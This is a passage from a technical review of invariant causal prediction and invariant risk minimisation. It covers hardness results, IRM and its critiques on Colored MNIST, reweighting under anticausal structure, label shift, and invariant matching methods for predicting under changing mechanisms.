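The number of sets to test doubles with each additional input. For 50 inputs it is about 10¹⁵, too many to try one by one. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, asked whether an algorithm could solve the problem without testing every set. They simplified it to two environments and linear regression, with variances and covariances known exactly so that there is no sampling error. The task is to decide whether any set of inputs has the same regression coefficients in both environments, with at least one coefficient nonzero.

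They prove that even this problem is NP-hard. The proof translates 3SAT, a standard logic puzzle, into a pair of environments. The task in 3SAT is to decide whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Checking a proposed answer is easy, but nobody knows a fast method that finds one in every case, and most computer scientists suspect that none exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP). Similarly, checking whether a given set is invariant takes only two regressions, but finding an invariant set may require trying an enormous number of sets.

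The problem remains NP-hard even when the environments differ enough to determine the right answer uniquely. Gu and colleagues show that approximation is also hard: if P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a reasonable prediction error for the invariant rule in general. Choosing a few relevant inputs in an ordinary regression is also a search over subsets, but there the lasso avoids the search and still predicts well under mild conditions.

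This is a worst-case result, so it does not show how often hard cases arise in practice. Extra assumptions can exclude them. Gu and colleagues propose a method that adds a penalty to pooled regression. The penalty on each input depends on an upper bound on how much predictions can vary between environments when that input is included. The user chooses how much computation to use for these bounds. A small amount is enough to find the causal coefficients if the variables have a suitable low-dimensional structure, but the method again needs the full search in the general case.

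Another method, environment-invariant linear least squares (EILLS), which Fan and colleagues published in 2024, adds a penalty to the pooled squared error. The penalty is zero only if the rule is the best one for the chosen inputs in every environment. EILLS assumes that Y follows a linear equation whose noise is uncorrelated with Y's parents in every environment. It also assumes that any set of inputs containing one correlated with the noise has different regression coefficients in at least two environments. An undisturbed effect of Y violates this second assumption, so EILLS would keep X2 in the second row of the earlier table. When the assumption holds, EILLS needs no more data than ordinary regression, as Gu and colleagues note, but finding its exact solution takes exponential time.

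The neural method extends the same idea to nonlinear relations. It replaces the yes-or-no choice of whether to include each input with a smooth random approximation, which allows training by a form of gradient descent. This works well in practice, but training is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

Negative-weight distributionally robust optimisation (NegDRO) looks for coefficients that give the same prediction error in every environment. Zhang and colleagues explain that it works even with hidden common causes and does not search over subsets of variables. But it assumes that all the variables, not just Y, follow linear equations and that each intervention adds something to a variable, which rules out hard interventions such as gene knock-outs.

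Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data*, assign a probability to every set instead of accepting or rejecting it. Their method, Bayesian invariant prediction, computes

probability of S given the data ∝ prior probability of S × product over all observations of g(y | x_S) / p_e(y | x_S)

Here g is the distribution of Y given S fitted to the pooled data, and p_e is the same distribution fitted only to data from the observation's environment. If S is invariant, g and p_e nearly agree and each ratio is close to 1. Otherwise, the pooled distribution fits worse, and the product shrinks exponentially with the number of observations.

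Wu and colleagues prove that the probability concentrates on the true set as the number of environments and the number of observations in each grow. The proof assumes that only one set is invariant. By Patel's theorem, this assumption fails whenever the data include a variable that is neither a parent nor a descendant of Y. Their simulations avoid the problem because every variable that precedes Y enters the equation for Y. When several sets are invariant, the probability is spread over them, and Wu and colleagues suggest reporting the probability that each input belongs to the true set.

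Because the exact calculation covers all subsets of the inputs, they also offer an approximation for large problems, which they applied to 6,169 genes. The approximation treats each input's inclusion as independent of the others, so it can't represent a conclusion such as "either A or B, but not both", which one would want to report when two inputs are close substitutes.

Zhang and colleagues keep the exact search but organise it better. They call a set invariant if the regression coefficients and the mean squared error are the same in every environment. They assume the fixed linear equation for Y described earlier and no hidden common causes, though they also describe an extension that allows hidden common causes. The interventions on the inputs can take any form.

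They use mixed-integer programming, a type of optimisation that combines yes-or-no choices with continuous quantities. It can discard whole groups of subsets by proving that none of them can beat the best set found so far. If a user stops it early, it still gives a limit on how far its current solution is from the best one. Some problems will still take too long to solve, as the hardness result implies.

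One of the two procedures estimates the full set of parents and needs environments that differ enough to identify it. The other tests each input k separately by searching for the most nearly invariant set that excludes k. If even that set is clearly not invariant across environments, every invariant set must contain k, so k is a parent. This follows ICP's logic but takes one optimisation per input instead of one test per subset. The guarantee against false causes holds approximately in large samples.

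Zhang and colleagues report that their tests find more parents than ICP, partly because ICP's usual linear version can miss changes in the coefficients. That version fits one pooled regression and compares the mean and variance of the errors between environments. Suppose Y := X + noise in one environment and Y := −X + noise in the other, with everything else equal. The pooled slope is 0, the errors have the same mean and variance in both environments, and ICP accepts X although its effect has reversed. Comparing the coefficients directly would reveal the change.

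### The whole graph from three environments

The methods above look only for the causes of one target. *Causal learning with the invariance principle* (Montagna and Locatello, 2026) proves that data from a base environment and two others can be enough to identify the entire causal graph, however many variables it contains. This result extends Montagna's theorem, described earlier, from Gaussian noise to noise with any distribution.

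In return, the theorem makes stronger assumptions about the functions in the model, which must all be the same in every environment, so that only the noise may change. The graph must have no cycles and no hidden common causes. As in the earlier theorem, a smooth, invertible function must link the noise variables to the observed ones. This rules out a yes-or-no variable such as a diagnosis, because one can't recover a continuous noise value from it. It also rules out the drug example with the unrecorded gene, because two unrecorded quantities enter the equation for Y. Every noise term, including the one in Y, must also differ from the base in both other environments, whereas ICP requires the noise in Y to stay the same.

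The derivation is easiest to follow with two variables, X1 and Y := X1 + U, where X1 and U are independent and normal with mean 0. Their variances are

| Environment | Variance of X1 | Variance of U |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 1 |
| First | 2 | 4 |
| Second | 4 | 2 |

For each of the last two environments, take the logarithm of the base density minus the logarithm of that environment's density. Any term that comes only from the shared functions cancels in this difference. Then measure how fast the difference changes as y increases with x1 held fixed:

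- First environment: −(1 − 1/4)·(y − x1) = −0.75·(y − x1)
- Second environment: −(1 − 1/2)·(y − x1) = −0.5·(y − x1)

The ratio of the two rates is 1.5 at every point. If we vary x1 instead and hold y fixed, the two rates are −0.5·x1 + 0.75·(y − x1) and −0.75·x1 + 0.5·(y − x1). Their ratio is 0.67 at x1 = 1, y = 1, but 1.5 at x1 = 0, y = 1. Only the ratio for the cause depends on the value of the other variable. With other functions and noise distributions, the effect's ratio may vary, but it still depends only on the effect's own noise and is therefore independent of the cause.

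In a larger graph, a variable without children has a ratio that is independent of all the other variables. Repeatedly finding and removing such a variable gives an order of the variables from causes to effects. Known methods can then recover the individual arrows.

The changes in noise must not be too similar. In the original running example, X1 and the noise in Y always have the same variance s. The ratio is then constant for both variables, and the procedure can't identify which is the cause. No other procedure could do so from these two variables alone, because the reverse model, X1 := Y/2 + noise of variance s/2, fits their joint distribution equally well for every s.

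The same assumptions also identify the model's functions, up to a relabelling of each noise variable. Three environments are then enough to compute counterfactuals as well.

Montagna and Locatello used simulated graphs with 3 to 20 variables and 3,000 observations per environment to test an algorithm based on the proof. The order it inferred would rule out about 10% of the true arrows in graphs with three variables and 30% in graphs with 20, while four established methods did no better than a random order. But the comparison was uneven, because those methods are designed for data from a single environment, which cannot determine the order in these models. Montagna and Locatello present the algorithm mainly as a check on the theory, and leave open what one can learn about the graph when only some of the noise terms change.

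## Learning invariant representations when the causal variables are not observed

Invariant causal prediction and its successors select from recorded variables, such as a dose or a lamp setting. In an image, the recorded variables are pixels, and no single pixel causes a disease or makes an animal a cow. Arjovsky and colleagues argue that the causal relations in such data are between the real-world things the image shows. A learner therefore has to extract features that correspond to those things and find which features have an invariant relation to the target.

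Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, discuss a deep learning model for detecting diabetic retinopathy (damage to the blood vessels of the retina) in photographs. Its performance differed considerably between 11 clinics in Thailand. Possible causes included room lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of pupil-dilating eye drops. If nurses leave the light on more often for patients who see poorly, brightness also becomes a sign of the disease, but its reliability depends on the clinic.

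### Graphs with hidden factors

Let C stand for the hidden factors that have an invariant relation to the target Y, and V for those whose relation to Y varies. The input is a function of both:

X := g(C, V)

The learner observes X, Y and the environment, but not C, V or the function g. Most theorems assume that X contains enough information to recover at least C. Three graphs are common, and in all of them the relation between V and Y differs between environments.

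| Graph | Example | Does V add information about Y once C is known? |
|---|---|---|
| C → Y → V | The running example, if the learner had only mixtures of X1 and X2 | Yes |
| V ← C → Y | An annotator names an animal by its shape, and the species affects where it stands | No |
| C ← Y → V | A disease damages blood vessels and also affects how staff light the room | Yes |

In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) call the invariant features fully informative if nothing else in X helps predict Y once they are known, and partially informative otherwise. In the running example, X1 is only partially informative because X2 contains information about the noise in Y. They expect the invariant features to be fully informative in most human-labelled datasets, since annotators judge the object and ignore the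 background. Blurred pictures are an exception, because annotators may use the background to guess.

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) study the third graph, with normally distributed features whose averages depend on Y. They note that the arrow could equally well go from C to Y, because one cannot determine its direction from the data in their model.

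### One classifier for every environment

Arjovsky and colleagues proposed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) in 2019. IRM splits a predictor into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. (They call w a classifier even when Y is a number.) The representation should make the same classifier optimal in every environment.

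Under squared error, the best classifier predicts the mean of Y for each value of the features. The requirement is therefore that

E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in any two environments where the value h occurs.

This is invariance of the mean, the weaker kind. Many representations have it, including one that discards the whole input, so IRM looks for the most accurate. If R_e is the average error in environment e, the problem is to

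minimise the sum of R_e(w∘Φ) over the training environments, subject to: in each of them, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower error than w.

This is pooled learning with added constraints, which make the problem hard to solve because checking each one means solving another optimisation problem.

Arjovsky and colleagues first tried penalising the distance between w and the best linear classifier in each environment. This fails when the representation shrinks X2 by some factor c, because the best classifier then multiplies its weight on X2 by 1/c to compensate. The distance grows without limit as c approaches 0, then drops to zero at c = 0, so gradual training would never arrive there. Instead they let Φ output the prediction itself and fixed w as multiplication by 1. The practical version, IRMv1, is to

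minimise the sum over environments of R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1)².

The slope is nonzero if making all the predictions slightly larger or smaller would reduce the error in that environment. The user chooses λ, and λ = 0 gives pooled learning.

For the rule a·X1 + b·X2 in the running example, the slope in an environment with noise variance s is

2·[s·(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b²]

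It can be zero at both s = 10 and s = 20 only if the expression in round brackets and b² are both zero. So b = 0 and a² = a, which leaves "predict X1" and "predict 0". The IRM solution is "predict X1" because its error is lower. A third environment would not change the answer.

With a finite λ, minimising the IRMv1 objective leaves some weight on X2, even with unlimited data. The weight is 0.46 when λ = 100. Reducing it to 0.1 takes a λ of about 16,000, and reducing it to 0.01 takes about 18 million. Even with a weight of 0.01, an intervention that sets X2 to 1,000,000 produces a squared error of about 100 million. The penalty is weak near the right answer because each environment's condition describes an ellipse in the plane of a and b, and the two ellipses touch at (1, 0) without crossing. A rule slightly off that point therefore almost satisfies both conditions.

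### How many environments are needed

Arjovsky and colleagues allow the interventions described at the start, which leave the mean of Y given its parents unchanged. Their main theorem concerns linear models. Y is a weighted sum of hidden causes plus independent noise, and X is a linear mixture of these causes and other factors, which may be correlated with the noise in any way. If X has d components and the representation keeps r dimensions of them, an invariance found in training holds in all allowed environments, provided that there are more than

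d − r + d/r

training environments and that they are in "linear general position". The second condition means, roughly, that each environment removes another possible wrong solution, instead of repeating what the others already imply.

For the running example, d = 2 and r = 1, so the theorem requires four environments, although two were enough. For a small image of 392 numbers and a one-dimensional representation, it requires 784. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic and report that two environments are often enough in practice. They have no equivalent theorem for nonlinear models.

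The environments must also differ in distribution while preserving the invariant relation. Two random halves of one dataset have the same distribution, so comparing them cannot show which relations are stable. Splitting the data by an arbitrary variable creates differences, but it can also destroy the invariant relation. Dividing patients by an effect of their disease, for example, would make the link between the disease and its causes differ between the groups, even if it was stable before the split.

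Rosenfeld and colleagues object that the theorem does not show which representation the IRM objective will select. For a representation of rank r, the theorem states when passing the test in training implies true invariance, but it does not link r to the solution of the optimisation problem.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on an altered version of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They built each example in four steps.

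1. Assign a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 25% to obtain the final label.
3. Choose a colour that matches the final label, except with probability 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.
4. Colour the digit red or green accordingly.

A perfect reader of digits is right 75% of the time everywhere. Someone who looks only at the colour is right 80% or 90% of the time in training but 10% of the time in the test. These are the accuracies that Arjovsky and colleagues reported in 2019:

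| Method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled learning | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Pooled learning on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

IRMv1 was clearly better than pooled learning in the test environment and came within about six points of a model without access to the colours. But the comparison unfairly favoured IRMv1. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) points out that the settings for IRMv1 were the ones that gave the best results when the test environment was included, while the settings for pooled learning were arbitrary.

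Kamath and colleagues repeated the experiment with squared error and 100 random settings for each method. IRMv1 still generally had a much lower test error. However, someone choosing a network using only the training environments would have picked one that did notably worse in the test than always predicting 0.

### Predictors that pass the penalty but are not invariant

Kamath and colleagues reduced Colored MNIST to two bits to study the gap between IRM and IRMv1. Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The digit D disagrees with Y with probability α, which is the same in every environment, and the colour V disagrees with Y with probability β, which varies.

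Let the prediction be u when digit and colour both indicate 1, and v when the digit indicates 1 but the colour indicates −1. In the two mirrored cases, it is −u and −v. The slope of the squared error is linear in β, so if it is zero at two values of β, it is zero at all of them. Further environments therefore cannot exclude any solution for which the slope is zero in the first two.

For α = 0.1, the condition has four solutions. Two ignore the colour, as they should: u = v = 0 and u = v = 0.8. The other two satisfy u + v = 1.25. One of these, u = 0.96 and v = 0.29, depends heavily on the colour but has the lowest average error of the four in training environments with β = 0.2 and β = 0.25, so IRMv1 approaches it as λ grows. The table shows half the mean squared error.

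| Environment | Pooled rule | Full IRM | Limit of IRMv1 | Predict 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.2 (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
| β = 0.25 (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.5 |
| β = 0.9 (test) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.5 |

In this model, a stronger penalty makes the predictor rely more on colour, and the predictor then performs worse than pooled learning in the test environment. The unwanted solutions exist only when the label noise α is below about 14.6%, so the original Colored MNIST, where α is 25%, does not have them under squared error.

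The assumptions about the causal model hold here, since D has a stable relation to Y and the training environments differ in how strongly colour is related to Y. The failure comes from replacing IRM with IRMv1, which checks only whether rescaling all the predictions would help. Full IRM lets the classifier map each output to any other value, and under that test 0.29 is not the right prediction for its case in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues had noted that a linear classifier might allow such predictors, and suggested future work on penalties for richer classifiers.

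The effect was milder in real networks. When Kamath and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits with these values of α and β, IRMv1 and pooled learning did about equally well in the test environment.

Limited data cause another problem, because relations that are invariant in the population differ slightly between samples. To imitate this, Kamath and colleagues changed α from 0.25 to 0.245, 0.255 and 0.251 in three environments and made similarly small changes to β. "Predict 0" was then the only rule of the linear form that still had zero slope in every environment. A λ that is too large therefore leads to a useless predictor, but in the running example a λ of 100 was still far too small. Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to choose λ.

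*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports what looks like such a collapse. On two variants of Colored MNIST, one version of IRMv1 ended with a risk of 0.69 in both training and test, the log loss of giving each label a probability of 50%. A different training procedure for IRMv1 reduced the test risk to 0.47 on one variant but left it at 0.69 on the other. The paper's alternative, MRI-v1, reached 0.29 and 0.64, close to the 0.24 and 0.58 of a reference model.

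Even full IRM can select a poor predictor when several are invariant. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, the predictors 0.3·X1 and 0.3·X2 are both invariant. The first has an error of 0.47 in every environment, while the second has an error of 0.47 + 0.09·θ, where θ depends on the environment. The distribution of X2 varies across environments, although the conditional distribution of Y does not. If θ is negative in all the training environments, IRM selects the second predictor, even though its error is higher than the first's wherever θ is positive.

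### Too few environments

Rosenfeld and colleagues found that, in their linear model, IRM recovers the best invariant predictor if the number of training environments exceeds the number of varying features, leaving aside degenerate cases. Otherwise, if the averages of the varying features are linearly independent across environments, a representation that uses some of these features also satisfies IRM's constraint and has a lower error than the best invariant predictor.

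A small example shows how this happens. Let Y be 1 or −1 with equal probability. The invariant feature C has average Y, and two varying features A and B have these averages:

| Environment | Average of A | Average of B |
|---|---|---|
| First training environment | Y | 2Y |
| Second training environment | 2Y | Y |
| Test environment | −Y | −2Y |

All three features have independent normal noise with variance 1. Neither A nor B alone has an invariant relation to Y, but their sum has mean 3Y and variance 2 in both training environments, so the best classifier that uses C and A + B is the same in both. This classifier is right 99% of the time in training, compared with 84% for C alone, so IRM selects it. In the test environment it is right only 7% of the time. The sum alone is right 98% of the time in training, so IRM can even rank a predictor that ignores C above one that uses only C.

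A third training environment would expose the problem unless the averages of A and B happened to add up to 3Y again. But an image generally has very many varying features, and Rosenfeld and colleagues consider it unlikely that anyone will have more environments than varying features. The mechanisms behind C are as stable as IRM requires, but the diversity assumption fails because the training environments do not show enough of the ways in which the other mechanisms can change.

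For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that looks invariant in training but is not. Each training environment occupies a region in the space of varying features. The predictor uses only C inside these regions and, like pooled learning, uses all the features elsewhere. Hardly any training examples lie outside the regions, so the penalty is tiny.

Suppose there are two training environments and 100 varying features with noise variance 1. The theorem then allows a predictor that differs from the invariant predictor on at most four training examples in a million. Now take a test environment at least 34 units from both training environments and their mirror images, which corresponds to a shift of 3.4 standard deviations in every feature. There, this predictor agrees with pooled learning on at least 98% of examples. If the varying features also reverse their relation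 to Y strongly enough, nearly all its predictions are wrong.

This existence proof shows that a small penalty in training guarantees nothing about distant environments, but not that training a network would produce such an odd predictor. The only remedy that follows from the theorem is to collect training environments that cover the whole space of possible changes. Rosenfeld and colleagues remark that one could then expect pooled learning to do just as well.

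### When the invariant features determine the label

One might expect invariant learning to be easiest when the invariant features are fully informative, since the varying features then have nothing to offer. Ahuja and colleagues show that classification can still go wrong. Let an animal's shape C be 0 or 1, and let Y equal C. The brightness of the background, V, is also 0 or 1 and agrees with C most of the time, with a frequency that differs between environments. Consider the rule

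predict 1 if C + 0.5·V is at least 0.75

The rule is right for all four combinations of C and V, so its error rate is zero in every environment. If error is the share of wrong answers, the IRM constraint cannot exclude the rule, even with infinitely many such environments. The rule fails when a new environment contains a background of brightness 2, because it then predicts 1 for either shape.

Pooled learning and IRM both succeed, even with rules that depend on V, if every combination of C and V in future environments has already occurred in training. Both can fail when V takes new values, which breaks this assumption. Arjovsky and colleagues had likewise suggested that pooled learning does well on human annotations because the labelling process is nearly deterministic and shared between environments.

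If C can take new values and the training data leave a gap between the two classes, no algorithm can guarantee success. Several boundaries fit inside the gap, and they classify points further out differently. Linear regression avoids this problem because a line estimated in one region determines the predictions everywhere else.

For cases where only V takes new values, Ahuja and colleagues proposed adding an information bottleneck, which favours representations that contain the least information needed to predict well. In the example, C alone contains one bit and is enough to predict Y. Adding V increases the information without improving the prediction, so the bottleneck removes V. In practice, they add the variance of the predictions, times a constant, to the IRMv1 objective.

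The bottleneck can also do harm when used without the invariance penalty. Suppose that Y depends, with some noise, on whether two invariant features agree, and that V is a fairly accurate copy of Y. Then V is simpler and more predictive than the two invariant features, so the bottleneck favors it. Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommend the combined method when the kind of problem is unknown. The table gives the error rates they reported on two artificial classification tasks, where a reference model trained without the misleading association made almost no errors.

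| Invariant features | Environments | Pooled | IRMv1 | Pooled + bottleneck | IRMv1 + bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully informative | 3 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Fully informative | 6 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Partially informative | 3 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Partially informative | 6 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

The combined method did well in the first row and fairly well in the last, but with six environments and fully informative features it was hardly better than guessing. In that case, the bottleneck without IRMv1 worked reliably.

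The distinction also limits what one can conclude from Colored MNIST. In that dataset, the digit is only partially informative, because the colour contains information about the flipped labels that the digit does not. Ahuja and colleagues cite a variant with a fully informative digit, on which IRM did no better than pooled learning.

### When the target causes the input

Wang and Veitch ask which causal structures make IRM appropriate. They assume that some hidden factors, such as room lighting, affect the input but not the target, and that a hidden common cause links them to the target. Only the distribution of this common cause differs between environments. They prove that every such problem has one of three structures.

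| Structure | Example | Invariant distribution | Is IRM appropriate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anticausal: Y affects C | Retinopathy damages the vessels in the photograph | C given Y | Usually not, unless one reweights the data |
| Confounded descendant: C affects Y, and the common cause reaches Y only through C | Predicting a disease from medical tests that reflect its causes and effects | Y given C | Yes |
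| Confounded outcome: C affects Y, and the common cause also affects Y directly | Predicting whether readers will find a product review helpful | C | Not without further assumptions |

The two clinics described earlier are an anticausal case. IRM assumes that the mean of Y given the invariant features stays the same, and this assumption fails when the base rate of Y changes, as it did between the clinics.

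Wang and Veitch's fix, g-IRM, weights each example with target value y by P0(y)/P_e(y), where P0 is a reference distribution of the target and P_e is its distribution in environment e. If both clinics are reweighted so that half the patients are ill, a patient who tests positive has an 82% chance of being ill in either clinic. The shared classifier is then correct for the reference base rate, but its error can be higher in a new environment with a different base rate. Wang and Veitch argue that base rates often change little in practice.

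The experiment used the two-bit version of Colored MNIST with α = 0.25 and four training environments, in which 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% of the labels were −1. IRMv1 learned to predict 1 only when digit and colour both indicated 1, a rule that is right 42.5% of the time in the test environment. With reweighting, IRMv1 ignored the colour almost completely and reached 75%, the best possible test accuracy.

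They then reversed the arrow between digit and target, so that the digit caused Y and the differences in base rate came from the digit. With this change, plain IRMv1 found the right rule, and the reweighted version always predicted 0. Reweighting had made a stable relation vary across environments. Before reweighting, the digit agreed with Y 75% of the time in every environment. Afterwards, it agreed about 61% of the time in the two most unbalanced environments and 72% in the other two.

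Practitioners often balance the classes before training without mentioning it, because they regard it as a technical convenience. Wang and Veitch's experiments show that this step assumes a particular causal direction. In the original Colored MNIST, both labels were equally common in every environment, so the two versions of IRM gave the same result.

Augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, works for all three structures. If the alterations reproduce every possible value of the unwanted factors and change nothing else, training the model to give the same output for all copies removes the influence of those factors. Wang and Veitch call this ideal version the gold standard. In practice, people have to guess which alterations to use, and a wrong guess can change the target. Adjusting the brightness of a retinal photograph is harmless, but recolouring a bird may make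 it look like another species.

### Sharing a code instead of a classifier

*On the Limits of Maximal Coding Rate Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Generalisation* (Zhou, Bi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of what environments must share still matters. It examines maximal coding rate reduction (MCR²), which trains a network to spread the features of the whole dataset widely while keeping those of each class within a compact subspace. Researchers value MCR² because it leads to networks whose layers have a clear mathematical purpose.

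Zhou and colleagues trained an image network with MCR² on the Waterbirds dataset. In the training pictures, 95% of waterbirds appear against water and 95% of landbirds appear against land. On test pictures with the opposite backgrounds, the network classified 57% of the landbirds and 11% of the waterbirds correctly. Its overall accuracy on these pictures was 47%, slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing.

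Their theoretical model has one perfectly stable feature, C = Y, and one varying feature, V, which disagrees with Y with probability δ. The value of δ differs between environments. They assume that the relation between C and Y is stable but make no causal assumption about how it arises. The MCR² score of a representation that uses only V falls short of the maximum by

½ · log(1 + a²/(1 + a) · δ(1 − δ))

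where a depends on the precision of the code. With a = 8 and δ = 0.001, the score is more than 99% of the maximum. If V then disagrees with Y 99.9% of the time in a new environment, so is the error rate. All combinations of C and V occur in training, so the problem is not one of unfamiliar inputs, as it was with the bright background.

Zhou and colleagues then added an invariance requirement, modelled on IRM, that the same coding operator be optimal in every training environment. A representation that uses only V satisfies this requirement exactly, yet a classifier trained on it can be wrong almost every time after the correlation reverses. They conclude that reliable guarantees need an additional assumption or principle about the relation between features and target.

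The original IRM constraint does concern that relation, and with squared error or log loss it would exclude V in this model. When V is 1, the probability that Y is 1 is 1 − δ. Because δ changes with the environment, so does the best prediction under these losses. The constraint would not exclude V if the loss only counted wrong answers, because predicting Y = V gives the lowest error rate available from V in every environment where δ is below one half.

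## Predicting when the target's own mechanism changes

Most of the methods described so far assume that the mechanism of the target Y is stable. If it changes, there is usually no invariant set of inputs, and even the regression on Y's parents can predict badly. A learner can sometimes compensate for this change if Y has an effect whose own mechanism stays the same. A change in Y then alters the distribution of that effect, which the learner can measure in unlabelled data (new inputs without values of Y).

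### Estimating a new base rate

The two clinics described earlier are the simplest case. The test comes out positive for 90% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones in both, but the base rate of the disease differs. Correcting a model trained in the first clinic requires the second clinic's base rate p, which the clinic can work out without diagnosing anyone. Its share of positive results, q, must satisfy

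q = 0.9·p + 0.2·(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.7·p

If 27% of the results are positive, the base rate is p = (0.27 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.1. Bayes' rule with this rate gives the correct probabilities of disease for the second clinic.

Researchers call this kind of change label shift: the distribution of Y changes, but the distribution of the inputs given Y does not. The correction needs a fairly large batch of new patients, because dividing by 0.7 magnifies the sampling error in q. With 100 patients, the estimated base rate has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so a true rate of 10% could easily come out as 4% or 16%. With 1,000 patients, the standard error is 2 points. The error is much larger with a poor test. If the test were positive for 50% of ill patients and 40% of healthy ones, the divisor would be 0.1, and the standard error with 1,000 patients would be about 16 points.

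Unlabelled data do not help if Y has no effects among the inputs. Du and Xiang (2022) point out in *Learning Invariant Representations under General Interventions on the Response* that the input distribution then contains no information about Y's new mechanism, so the same inputs could go with completely different targets.

### Matching one regression to another

Du and Xiang use the same idea in linear models where the influence of Y's causes changes. Their main example is

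Y := a·X1 + X2 + noise,  X3 := Y + X1 + noise

where X1, X2 and the two noise terms are independent with variance 1. The coefficient a differs between environments and may take any value in a new one. Everything else is fixed.

There are two ways to estimate Y in this model. One is a·X1 + X2 and the other is X3 − X1, and their errors are independent with variance 1. The best prediction is therefore their average:

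½·(a·X1 + X2) + ½·(X3 − X1)

This formula contains a, and estimating a directly would require values of Y from the new environment. But one can regress X3 on X1 and X2 without knowing Y, and the fitted values are

F = (a + 1)·X1 + X2

Since a·X1 + X2 equals F − X1, the best prediction becomes

½·F − X1 + ½·X3

The weights in this formula are the same for every a. To obtain F in a new environment, one only has to rerun the regression of X3 on X1 and X2. The table shows the mean squared errors when a is 1 and 2 in two equally large training environments and −3 in a new one.

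| Rule | Training | New environment |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on Y's parents: 1.5·X1 + X2 | 1.25 | 21.25 |
| Pooled regression: 0.11·X1 + 0.44·X2 + 0.56·X3 | 0.56 | 4.5 |
| Matching: ½·F − X1 + ½·X3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predict 0 | 4.5 | 11 |

The regression on Y's parents has the strongest guarantees when Y's mechanism is stable, but here it does worse than always predicting 0. Pooled regression does better because it gives weight to X3, which reflects the new value of a.

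Du and Xiang call the relation behind the third row the invariant matching property. It holds if the best linear prediction of Y from some set of inputs equals

λ × (the best linear prediction of one input from others) + a weighted sum of the inputs

with the same λ and the same weights in every environment. The reason it can hold is that both predictions depend on the changing mechanism only through the mean of Y given its parents, here a·X1 + X2. One can therefore express this mean in terms of F and substitute it into the prediction of Y.

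A learner can find the weights without knowing the equations by regressing Y on the inputs and F, using labelled data from at least two environments in which the regression for F differs. With only one environment, F is a fixed sum of X1 and X2, so many combinations of weights fit equally well.

X2 can replace X3 in this role as long as its mechanism is stable, though predicting X2 from X1 and X3 uses different weights. Predicting X1 from X2 and X3 doesn't work, because that prediction depends nonlinearly on a. If the mechanisms of some inputs change along with that of Y, Du and Xiang require Y to have at least one child that has a stable mechanism and is not a descendant of a child whose mechanism changes.

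Changes in the noise of Y are harder to handle. In the example above, they should make the weight on X3 vary, and the only relation that still holds is F − X1 = a·X1 + X2. This relation predicts Y correctly on average but does not use an individual's own value of X3.

In the original running example, X1 → Y → X2, the noise in Y has variance s and the best weights are 1/(s + 1) on X1 and s/(s + 1) on X2. Regressing X2 on X1 gives a slope of 1 for every s, so a change in s affects only the residuals, whose variance v is s + 1. Unlabelled inputs are therefore enough to calculate the best weights, which are 1/v on X1 and 1 − 1/v on X2. At s = 100, this adapted rule has an error of 0.99, compared with 1.27 for the pooled rule and 100 for "predict X1". At s = 0.1, the corresponding errors are 0.09, 0.88 and 0.1.

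### Tests of the matching property

Du and Xiang tested the method in 2022 on random linear models with nine variables, five training environments and five test environments. When they changed the coefficients of Y's causes by up to 2 in training and up to 10 in the tests, their method had lower errors than ordinary regression. Stabilised regression and another method designed for shifts in the mean did not improve on ordinary regression. Du and Xiang's *An Invariant Matching Property for Distribution Generalization under Intervened Response* reports similar simulations with ten inputs. Reducing the number of training environments from five to two increased their method's error only slightly.

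The search for matching relations takes a lot of computation because it covers every combination of an input to predict, a set of inputs to predict it from, and a set of inputs to predict Y from. Du and Xiang's formula gives about 143 million combinations for 15 inputs, so they suggest selecting a smaller number of inputs first.

They also tried to predict daily COVID cases in 2020 from 12 features, such as temperature and the number of tests. They trained on five cities in the western US and tested on eight other places, mostly in the east. Stabilised regression found no invariant sets, which suggests that the relation between the features and cases differed across the training cities.

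The matching method had a lower error than ordinary regression in five of the eight places. In the four places with the fewest cases, its average error was 0.117, compared with 0.168 for ordinary regression, but only because of Manhattan. Ordinary regression did better on average in the other three. In the four places with the most cases, the average error was 0.506 for matching and 0.554 for ordinary regression. This is weak evidence for the method, and nobody knows which mechanisms changed between these places.

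### Splitting the prediction in two

Goddard and Xiang (2026), in *Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models*, extend the approach to targets that are classes, such as ill and healthy, and to nonlinear relations. They call their condition environment-label separation. It requires that, for some set of inputs S,

P(Y = y | X_S = x) in environment e = ρ_y(x, ψ_e(x))

The function ρ_y may differ between classes but must be the same in all environments. The function ψ_e may differ between environments but not between classes. The idea is to learn ρ_y from labelled training data and ψ_e from unlabelled test data.

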